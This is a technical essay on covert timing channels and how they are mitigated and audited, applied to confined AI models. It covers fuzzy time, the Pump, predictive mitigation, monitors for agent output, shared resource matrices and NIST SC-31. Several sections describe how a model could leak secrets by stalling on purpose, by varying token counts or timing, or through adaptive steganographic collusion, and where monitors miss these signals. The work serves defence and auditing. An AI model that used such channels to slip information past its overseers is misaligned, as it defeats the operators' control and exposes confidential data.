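Fuzzy time adds noise to the receiver's clock. Hu developed it at Digital Equipment Corporation in response to fast hardware timing channels. He designed it for the VAX security kernel, which ran several virtual machines on one computer and was designed to meet the A1 security rating.

Gray's *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* (1993) describes the channel that worried Hu most. Several processors share one memory and reach it over the same set of wires, the bus. When a program on one processor floods the bus with requests, requests from the others take longer. A program with access to secrets could send them by alternating between flooding the bus and leaving it idle, and a program on another processor could read the pattern by timing its own requests. The channel carried more than 1,000 bits a second.

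The receiver can't measure speed without a clock. Making the system clock less precise isn't enough, because a program can build its own. Hu, Kahn and colleagues list several ways to do this in their patent on fuzzy time, *System and method for reducing timing channels in digital data processing systems*. For instance, a program can request disk transfers that finish at regular intervals, or watch a block of memory fill with data from a disk. It can also start writing to a terminal, cancel the command, and count the characters that got through.

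The kernel therefore blurred the timing of every event that a program could use as a clock. It generated two series of ticks, "down ticks" and "up ticks", each at random intervals averaging 20 milliseconds. When a program requested a disk transfer or another operation, the kernel waited for the next down tick to start it. When the operation finished, the kernel waited for the next up tick to notify the program. The kernel updated the system time only at ticks, and programs could read it only to a tenth of a second.

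This limited the receiver to about 50 readings a second instead of 1,000. Distinguishing more levels of bus traffic in each reading would recover little of the loss, since the bits per reading grow only with the logarithm of the number of levels. Each processor also had its own random ticks, so the sender couldn't tell when the receiver's next reading would begin.

Hu reported that fuzzy time cut the bus channel to less than 10 bits a second. Hu and a colleague told Gray that their team had got this figure by writing a sending program and a receiving program and measuring how fast they ran. Gray pointed out that such a test gives only a lower bound on capacity. He tried to calculate the capacity but failed, because even a tenth of a second of bus traffic allows $2^{100}$ different input patterns, too many for a computer to search. Using a simplified model of the system with the same 20-millisecond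 ticks, Trostle (1993) predicted a covert channel of roughly 50 bits a second. He proposed further measures, including a redesign of the scheduler.

Fuzzy time used 5% to 6% of the processor's capacity in benchmark tests. Its developers did not report how much it slowed responses, although every disk request had to wait for a tick each way. Gray considered it a poor fit for real-time systems, which need accurate clocks. It also needed more than 1,400 random bits a second, and the designers used a weaker random number generator to supply them fast enough. An attacker who could predict the ticks would undo much of the protection.

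Gray proposed an alternative whose channel capacity an analyst can calculate. Every 10 milliseconds, a random bit puts the bus into one of two modes. In secure mode, each processor gets a fixed turn on the bus whether it needs it or not, so no processor can slow another down. In ordinary mode, they compete as before. If a receiver can distinguish 100 levels of traffic, the capacity is just under 700 bits a second when the bus is always in ordinary mode, and it falls almost in proportion to the time spent in secure mode. The capacity is zero when the bus is always in secure mode, but each of ten processors could then use at most a tenth of the bus, even when the other nine were idle. The UC Davis lecture course *Foundations of Computer and Information Security* treats the choice between wasting resources on fixed shares and tolerating the covert channel as a policy decision.

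Gray's scheme protects only the bus and needs special hardware, while fuzzy time is implemented in software and slows every timing channel between programs on the machine. *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen* (Vattikonda, Das and Shacham, 2011) revisits fuzzy time for cloud computing, where customers' virtual machines share hardware.

Fuzzy time works only on receivers inside the machine. It might hinder another workload on the same GPU, or deprive an agent of the clock it would need to time its own actions. A manager outside the machine can still use a watch to time how long a "yes" or "no" takes to arrive, and ticks 20 milliseconds apart would barely disturb a delay of many seconds.

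### The Pump

*A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) introduced the Pump, which deals with acknowledgements, the short replies that confirm a message has arrived. The Pump is designed for a system in which a computer with low clearance sends messages to one with high clearance, and no secrets may pass back.

The low computer needs acknowledgements from the high one to determine whether to resend a message and when it can delete its copy. But the high computer can send information down by varying how long it takes to acknowledge each message. Limiting the rate of acknowledgements to meet the government's guidelines on covert channels would also limit the rate of messages.

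The Pump is a trusted device between the two computers. It stores incoming messages in a buffer and acknowledges each one as soon as it is stored. As long as the buffer has room, the low computer's waiting time doesn't depend on the high computer.

Once the buffer is full, the Pump can't accept another message until the high computer takes one out, so the high computer controls exactly how long the low computer waits. If the shortest possible acknowledgement takes $O$ seconds, the capacity can be as high as $1/O$ bits per second.

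Kang and Moskowitz added random delays to the acknowledgements to prevent this. The Pump keeps a moving average of how long the high computer takes to accept a message, and chooses delays so that the low computer waits about that long on average. The low computer then sends messages at roughly the rate at which the high one accepts them, and the buffer rarely fills.

This barely slows honest use, because the low computer couldn't have sent messages faster than that for long anyway. If the high computer stalls to send a signal, it raises the moving average, which slows every later acknowledgement and therefore every later signal.

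The delays follow an exponential distribution, in which short delays are common and there is no maximum. Kang and Moskowitz rejected delays drawn evenly from a fixed range because any wait longer than the known maximum must come from the sender, so the signal arrives without noise, as in the example of files A and B.

They put the remaining capacity at no more than

$$\frac{1}{nO}$$

bits a second for a buffer that holds $n$ messages. If an acknowledgement takes at least 10 milliseconds, a buffer of 50 messages would reduce the limit from 100 bits a second to 2. The argument for this bound is not a full proof. Kang and Moskowitz examined three strategies that a sender might use. For the third, in which the sender signals only by shifting the moving average, they said a complete analysis would be complicated and gave their judgement that the bound still holds.

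The Pump therefore only narrows the channel. The Naval Research Laboratory later built it, and Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck report difficulties with manufacturing and certification in their history of the project's first ten years.

The Pump suits data going into an AI system. If a department feeds personnel records to a confined model, the speed at which the model accepts them may reveal what they contain, and a Pump would hide most of that signal. It can't help with the answers, because a buffer can confirm that a question has arrived but can't supply an answer before the model produces it.

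### Predictive mitigation

In *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010) designed a "mitigator" that stands between a system and its observers and delays each output, so that the outputs' timing carries only a limited amount of information. The mitigator can be built without knowing how the system works. The researchers showed that such mitigators can meet any limit on leakage that the designer chooses, though this reduces performance.

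The mitigator predicts when outputs will be ready and releases them on that schedule. An output that is ready early waits for its slot. As long as the predictions hold, an observer who knows the schedule learns nothing from the timing. If an output isn't ready in time, the observer can see that its slot is empty. The mitigator then switches to a slower schedule, which makes another missed slot less likely.

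A simple version shows how this limits the leak. Suppose that questions are always waiting, the first schedule allows 20 seconds for each answer, and the mitigator doubles the interval after every failed prediction. If no answer takes more than five minutes, there can be at most four failures, which would raise the interval to 40, 80, 160 and finally 320 seconds.

The only information in the timing is when those failures happen. A day contains 4,320 slots of 20 seconds, so the number of possible histories is at most

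$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{4320}{k} \approx 1.5\times 10^{13},$$

which is about 44 bits. By comparison, an undefended system that answered every 20 seconds and leaked a single bit each time would leak 4,320 bits a day. A second day would add only about 4 bits to the limit, because doubling the number of slots adds one bit for each failure. The limit holds even if the model fails on purpose at moments of its own choosing.

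Predictive mitigation slows answers down. After four failures, every answer takes 320 seconds, including those the model finishes in 15. An operator can return to the fast schedule, but each return allows four more failures, which can leak about as many bits again. The method therefore works best when most answers take a similar time. If one question in a hundred takes twenty times as long as the rest, the schedule soon slows down to fit it.

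A limit of 44 bits a day would protect a large database very well, but a single failure could reveal a one-bit secret. For short secrets, the operator would have to start with an interval long enough that failures almost never happen, which amounts to a fixed time.

### Defences built for AI agents

Researchers still rely largely on experiments to measure how much information leaks despite a timing defence. Cock, Ge and colleagues recorded 2,000 hours of data on the seL4 operating system kernel. They wrote that designers can prove a well-built kernel has no storage channels, but that timing channels remain beyond formal analysis.

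Metere's monitor applies several of the older defences to an AI agent's outgoing messages. All text passes through a single checkpoint that offers ten kinds of defence. The early stages remove places where a message could hide data, such as invisible characters. The later stages control timing. One adds a random delay to each message. Another limits the rate and volume of messages, and can either round their sending times or release them at a steady pace.

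The monitor also keeps a budget of hidden bits for each destination, which refills at a rate the operator sets. For every message, a scanner estimates the most hidden data the content could hold, and the monitor subtracts that estimate from the budget. For example, 100 characters of base64, a common way of writing binary data as text, could hold up to 600 bits. When the budget runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages. The estimates are deliberately high, so harmless attachments use up the budget too. They are also based on content, so the budget doesn't count bits that an agent sends by choosing when to write.

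Metere tested the timing defences by having one program encode random bits in the gaps between messages and another try to recover them after the monitor had changed the sending times. Rounding left about a fifth of the channel open. With paced release, the estimated leak was zero.

The first result is plausible because it matches what the theory of rounding predicts. But Metere describes the leaky setting once as rounding alone and once as rounding with random delay, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed. The second result needs more caution because Metere ran each test only 20 times, too few to detect a small leak reliably, and used a fixed set of encoding programs that didn't adapt to the defence. He is also the paper's only author and works for Enclawed, whose product includes the monitor.

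Metere's paced release keeps messages *at least* one interval apart. If an agent writes faster than that, its messages come out evenly spaced and their timing reveals nothing, but if it stays silent for longer, anyone watching can see the gap. Closing this channel requires filling the empty slots with dummy messages, which the monitor sends only if the operator turns that option on. Metere acknowledges that an agent can always leak one bit by sending a message or not sending it.

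Paced release is also optional, because it makes users wait. Metere cites earlier research on network traffic which found that random delays and adaptive padding, which have less overhead, still leak information, and that only a constant transmission rate defeats a determined observer.

*AgenticOS* proposes an operating system for agents that combines similar defences. The system would collect an agent's outgoing requests and send them in fixed time windows. It would divide outputs into blocks of equal size and pad the last block with random data. For highly sensitive work, it would accept only fixed forms and lists of permitted values, and limit the number of requests. The paper presents a conceptual architecture and reports no implementation or test of these measures, so it is unknown how much leakage they would leave.

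A request budget can narrow a timing channel far more than longer windows do. Suppose an agent may send at most one request in each 10-second window. An hour has 360 windows, and the agent can use or skip each one, so the timing alone could carry 360 bits. If the agent also has a budget of three requests an hour, the number of possible patterns falls to about 7.8 million, or 23 bits. Lengthening the windows to a minute reduces that further, to 15 bits. The budget also doesn't delay any request that falls within it.

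### What suits a restricted answer

A system that answers "yes" or "no" can often send every answer after a fixed time, which is the strongest of these defences. For example, a manager asking about a personnel file loses little by waiting a minute. The operator can put a small program between the model and the manager to hold each finished answer until the minute is up. The model can start on the next question while the program waits, so the defence adds a delay but uses hardly any extra computing. The same program can remove token counts and give every message the same length.

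The operator also has to decide what to send if the model hasn't finished after a minute. Sending the answer when it is ready reveals how long it took. Sending an error message at the one-minute mark reveals only that the model ran out of time, but it adds a third possible output. Sending a default answer, such as "no", keeps the limit at 1 bit. But some of those answers will be wrong, and the operator can't tell the manager which ones without bringing back the third output.

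Handling questions in batches makes missed deadlines rarer. Suppose that answer times are independent and exponentially distributed, with a mean of 20 seconds. With a deadline of 30 seconds, 22% of single answers would be late. If the model works through 100 questions in a row and the operator releases all the answers together after 50 minutes, which allows the same 30 seconds per question, fewer than one batch in 10,000 would be late, because the long and short answers balance out. A model that stalled on purpose could still delay a batch. If the operator released late batches at a second fixed time, the stalling would convey at most one bit per batch, compared with one bit per answer when each has its own deadline.

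Fixed times are impractical when tasks vary greatly in length. The agents in the *AgentTime* experiment worked for anything from about a minute to 60 hours, so a fixed time long enough for every task would hold a one-minute result for 60 hours. An operator could instead round running times up to 1, 2, 4, 8 minutes and so on, up to 4,096 minutes. This would at most double the length of any run of a minute or more. But the 13 possible running times can carry 3.7 bits, almost four times as much as a yes-or-no answer. To lower that limit, the operator would have to make short tasks wait much longer or stop long ones early.

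A fixed time is also unsuitable where people can't wait, as when a shop's payment system uses a model to check purchases for fraud. In such cases the operator can limit the model's reasoning so that even the longest answer arrives quickly, at the risk of more mistakes on hard cases.

Holding back a finished answer hides the model's working time only from people who see the answer arrive. The provider's bill still depends on how many tokens the model used, and a neighbour on the same processor can still observe when it stopped working. To hide the work from anyone who sees the bill or shares the processor, the operator would have to make the model process the same number of tokens every time. If the limit is 2,000 tokens and a typical answer needs 400, this takes five times as much computing. Even this may not be enough for a mixture-of-experts model like the one Fu and colleagues tested.

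## How can a restricted AI system be audited?

An operator who fixes the release time and removes token counts may still overlook a channel or leave one that can carry more information than intended. Covert-channel analysis is the established way to check. Gligor's 1993 guide divides the work into four tasks: identify the channels, estimate the most information each can carry, handle each one under a stated policy, and test that the handling works. A May lecture at UC Davis (2026) still taught much the same approach.

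The guide leaves out channels that only a system's administrators could use, because administrators have easier ways to leak secrets. An audit of the personnel system can therefore focus on the managers who ask questions, the account holder and anyone watching the network.

### The shared resource matrix

To identify channels, an auditor needs a list of everything that one party can change and another can observe. In *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983), Kemmerer proposed writing this list as a table. Each row is an attribute of something that programs share, such as whether a file is locked, and each column is an operation that a program can request. The auditor writes M where an operation modifies the attribute and R where the operation reads it.

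The auditor crosses off any row that lacks either letter, because it can't be a channel. A row with both is a storage channel if the sender can force the attribute to change, the receiver can detect the change, and the two have some way to start communicating and stay synchronized. For a timing channel, the receiver also needs a clock, and the sender must be able to change how long the receiver waits.

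Kemmerer then gives each use of an attribute one of four labels:

- L: the two parties may already communicate legally, so the channel adds nothing.
- N: the receiver learns nothing useful.
- S: the sender and the receiver are the same.
- P: a potential covert channel exists.

A language model has no list of separately written operations, so the columns of the table below list the parties instead. The table describes the personnel service, assuming each reply includes a token count, another department holds the account, and the server doesn't pad its messages.

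| Attribute | Model | Manager | Eavesdropper | Account holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | M | R (L) | | |
| Time of the reply | M | R (P) | R (P) | |
| Token count in the reply | M | R (P) | | |
| Monthly token total | M | | | R (P) |
| Size of the encrypted message | M | R (N) | R (P) | |
| Error instead of an answer | M | R (P) | R (P) | |
| Length of hidden reasoning | M | R, indirect (P) | R, indirect (P) | R, indirect (P) |
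| Text stored from earlier questions | | R, M (S or P) | | |
| Name of the model version | | R | | |

The same attribute can get different labels for different observers. The manager learns nothing new from the message size, having already seen the answer and the token count, but an eavesdropper may be able to infer the answer from it. Stored text gets an S if managers learn from a quick reply only that they asked about the same file a minute ago, and a P if the text was stored because a colleague asked a question. The last row is excluded because none of these parties can change the version name.

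The indirect entries come from a step Kemmerer calls transitive closure. In his example, a login operation reads the password file and then updates a list of active users. Anyone who can read the list might learn something about the passwords, so the auditor gives that reader an R for the password file too. The auditor repeats this until there are no more letters to add. In the personnel service, the time and the token count each give outsiders an indirect R for the length of the hidden reasoning.

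A matrix can miss channels if the information used to build it is incomplete. Kemmerer said that his method increases confidence in the search but doesn't guarantee that it finds every channel. For instance, a plain-English description of a system may not mention that a table has a maximum size, so analysts could miss that a program can signal by filling the table. Gligor describes a test on a version of Unix in which analysts built a matrix from the manuals and then checked it against an automated analysis of the source code. The manuals omitted about half of the relevant operations for one internal variable and a third for another. An operator who rents a model from a provider usually has only documentation like those manuals to work from.

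Automated tools can have the opposite fault of raising too many false alarms. On a Honeywell system called SCOMP, one tool left 68 possible leaks for people to examine, and only 14 of them were covert channels. Another tool reported 117 illegal flows in a program of about twenty lines, and all but one were false alarms. A method that examined the meaning of the code more closely avoided many false alarms, but applying it by hand to one operating system took two programmer-years.

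### Handling and testing

Once the auditor has a list of real channels, the guide calls for finding the maximum rate of each. It also recommends considering channels together, since a sender who uses several at once may be able to send at the sum of their rates. The auditor has to record the hardware and settings so others can repeat the measurements.

The operator can then eliminate a channel, limit it or audit its use. The guide gives two remedies for Lampson's billing channel. One is to stop charging individual users by consumption and set the same fixed limits for everyone. The other is to produce separate accounts for each level of secrecy. Similarly, the operator of an AI service could charge a flat fee per answer, or send usage reports only to people who are allowed to read the files.

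The guide suggests limiting a channel by putting delays where honest users rarely encounter them. Some channels work by causing errors, which are rare in normal use, so a delay before each error message slows the sender considerably but hardly affects other users. An AI service could delay its "incomplete" responses in the same way. Gligor also recommends delays that administrators can adjust, because the same software leaks faster on a faster machine.

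Auditing means keeping records that show when somebody uses a channel, in the hope of deterring them. Auditors generally can't tell from these records what a sender leaked, because the sender may have encrypted it first, and they can't separate information from noise unless the signal is a constant string of zeros or ones. For some timing channels, keeping such records is impractical. Language models are also hard to audit because a long delay looks the same in the log whether the question was hard or the model stalled on purpose.

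The guide criticises the 1985 rate thresholds because they take no account of what the secrets are. It gives two examples:

- A system holds 10,000 satellite images of crops, each of about 2 million bits, and has a channel that carries 10,000 bits a second. Leaking one image takes about 200 seconds, so in an hour a thief would get less than 0.2% of the collection. Gligor considers this threat negligible.
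- A system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours, and has a channel that carries 0.1 bits a second. A key leaks in under 11 minutes. Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits a second instead, so that a key expires before it gets out.

The tolerable rates in these examples differ by a factor of five million. Personnel secrets are closer to the keys.

The last task is testing. Designers may estimate a channel's rate before they add a defence, but they have to measure the rate that remains afterwards. A channel's worst-case rate can be far higher than its typical rate. Kemmerer's own team applied the matrix to a secure network device and found channels with a worst-case rate of 5,000 bits a second and a typical rate of 20. Noise would have lowered both figures in practice, but the team still redesigned the device to block or slow the channels.

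### What NIST requires

The current US counterpart of these rules is SC-31, Covert Channel Analysis. It is one of the security controls in Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST (2025) issued release 5.2.0 in August 2025, mainly to improve the security of software updates.

According to the text in CSF Tools' *SC-31*, an organisation that adopts the control must identify which aspects of communication within a system could serve as covert storage or timing channels, and estimate their maximum bandwidth. Three optional enhancements go further:

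- test some of the channels to find out which ones people could exploit;
- reduce the maximum bandwidth to values that the organisation sets;
- measure the bandwidth of chosen channels in the system's operational environment.

An earlier wording, which STIG Viewer reproduces, contrasts the operational environment with the one in which developers built the system. For an AI service, the two can differ greatly because other customers' requests affect the timing. According to NIST's guidance on the second enhancement, quoted in myctrl.tools' *SC-31(2) Maximum Bandwidth*, it usually isn't possible to eliminate covert channels completely, especially timing channels, without a significant loss of performance.

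Unlike the 1985 guideline, SC-31 sets no rates of its own. It is also absent from NIST's baselines, the sets of controls recommended as a starting point for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, so an organisation can meet the high baseline without looking for covert channels. NIST considers the analysis worthwhile where information could flow between security domains without authorisation, for instance in a system that holds export-controlled data and connects to outside networks. A model that reads confidential files and answers people who are not allowed to see them fits this description well.

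The guidance also says that developers are in the best position to find the channels. With a rented model, the knowledge needed to find them is split between the provider, who knows how the server works, and the operator, who knows what the secrets are and who can observe the replies.

### A worked audit

An auditor can find an upper limit on the leak without running any tests. Suppose that a service gives 10,000 yes-or-no answers a day. Its software releases each reply at one of eight set times after the question, and reports the token count only as one of four bands. A reply can then take $2 \times 8 \times 4 = 64$ distinguishable forms, so it can carry at most

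$$\log_2(2 \times 8 \times 4) = 6 \text{ bits},$$

and not the 1 bit that the list of answers suggests. Over a day this comes to 60,000 bits, or 7.5 kilobytes, which is about 0.7 bits a second. That would be enough for 468 random 128-bit encryption keys, compared with 78 if only the answers counted. Under the 1985 guideline the rate would have been acceptable in most settings, though high enough to call for auditing.

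The daily total applies to someone who sees every reply. A manager who sees only the replies to their own 20 daily questions can learn at most 120 bits a day.

The same calculation shows what each defence would achieve:

| What an observer can see | Forms a reply can take | Bits per reply | Bits per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, time and token band | 64 | 6 | 60,000 |
| Answer and time | 16 | 4 | 40,000 |
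| Answer and token band | 8 | 3 | 30,000 |
| Answer only | 2 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Answer or error message | 3 | 1.58 | 15,850 |
| Answer, error message or no reply | 4 | 2 | 20,000 |

Removing the token count and fixing the release time brings the limit back to 1 bit per reply. But if the system can also return an error message or fail to reply, there are four possible outcomes, and the limit doubles to 2 bits. *AgenticOS* lists this kind of signal as a separate channel, the presence channel.

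An extra form adds the most bits when there are few others. In the original service, one error message that always came at the same time and without a token count would raise the number of forms from 64 to 65 and add only 0.02 bits.

An operator who can't avoid errors can cap how many occur. If the service shuts down for the day after ten errors, fewer daily records are possible, and the most information a day's record can carry falls from 15,850 bits to about 10,100. This limit is the same whether the errors come from a fault or from a model that stalls on purpose.

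### What the count leaves open

The limit of 6 bits may be far above the real leak. The leak reaches 6 bits only if all 64 forms occur equally often and the secret alone determines which one appears. But a busy server delays some replies at random, and the release time and token count both depend on how long the model reasons. If each of the eight release times always came with one particular token band, only 16 forms could occur and the limit would be 4 bits.

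Estimating the mutual information from test runs, as in the example of files A and B, gives the other end of the range. With 64 possible forms, this takes many runs. For a test with two files, the Miller-Madow correction for chance differences is 0.23 bits after 200 runs and less than 0.005 bits after 10,000. A correction of 0.23 bits could hide a substantial leak.

Suppose the corrected estimate is 0.3 bits per reply. Ignoring sampling error, the capacity is then between 0.3 and 6 bits. An operator can plan around 0.3 bits if accidental leaks are the only concern and the test files resemble the real ones. An operator who thinks the model might signal on purpose should use 6 bits.

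*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* also estimates from samples how much 59 features of encrypted replies reveal about which of ten models produced them. It compares the estimate with the most that any number of features could reveal, which is 3.32 bits, the entropy of ten equally likely models. Its other results show why an auditor shouldn't add up leaks measured separately. Timing alone identified a prompt's category with 55.4% accuracy, but removing timing from the full set of features lowered accuracy by only 7.26 percentage points, because the remaining features carried much of the same information.

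### Why AI systems are harder to audit

An operating system follows code that an auditor can read, and Kemmerer advised updating the matrix whenever the system changes. But a new version of a language model might reason three times as long about certain files without changing any entry in the matrix. Providers can also change how they run a model without changing its name. Carlini and Nasr could at first tell requests to GPT-3.5 apart by timing, but within a month they did no better than chance, probably because of such a change.

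A sampled estimate therefore applies to one version of a model on one server setup, and the operator has to repeat the tests whenever either changes. The 6-bit limit holds for any model, because software outside the model sets the eight release times and the four token bands, as long as nobody changes that software.

But counting covers only the observables the auditor has thought of, and researchers keep finding more. McDonald and Bar Or review earlier attacks that used token lengths, total token counts, shared caches and faster methods of generating text. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* has since added an agent's ordinary choice of web pages to this list.

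*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that doesn't depend on a complete list of possible side channels. In the paper's example, an optical fibre officially carries data only in the strength of its light, but a sender could put more information into the light's polarisation or phase, which an inspector might never measure. The proposed device sits at the edge of an AI data centre, where it receives each message and transmits a new one. It resets the timing and fills the free fields in the message's header with random numbers that neither side can choose. Any property of the old signal that the device doesn't copy is lost, whether or not an auditor knew about it.

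Cankaya and colleagues designed the device for international agreements on AI, where a data centre's owner and its inspectors don't trust each other. They have published only a design, and estimate that a demonstration would take a small team of engineers a few months.

The same idea can be applied to the small program that holds each yes-or-no answer until a fixed time. The program can write a new message from the one permitted bit instead of passing on the model's message. The auditor can then inspect that program instead of every property of the model's reply. Tool calls, power use and the load on neighbouring programs bypass it, so they still need their own rows in the matrix.

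Another weakness of tests for deliberate signalling is that they usually look for known ways of hiding data. Metere's estimates of residual capacity, many of them zero, came from fifteen encoding programs. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) points out that a capable model can change its way of signalling as it runs, although a signal that is harder to detect can carry less data. Such tests can prove that a channel is open, but an auditor needs to count the values that the software allows to show that it is closed.

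Random checks of past traffic don't depend on knowing the encoding. In Cankaya and colleagues' scheme, the inspectors receive a hash of everything that enters or leaves the data centre. They can later pick records at random, and the owner must produce the matching data for a separate facility to check by rerunning the computation. If a fraction $p$ of the records is false, $k$ checks find at least one of them with probability

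$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With 3,200 checks, inspectors have a 96% chance of catching an owner who misreports one record in a thousand, however much traffic the data centre handles.

This works against a large, continuing leak but can easily miss a short one. If somebody tampers with a single reply among a day's 10,000, checking 3,200 of them has only a 32% chance of including it. Rerunning the computation also can't detect a leak in a reply that the declared model would itself produce. If the model outputs "no" to signal something about a file, the rerun will output "no" as well.
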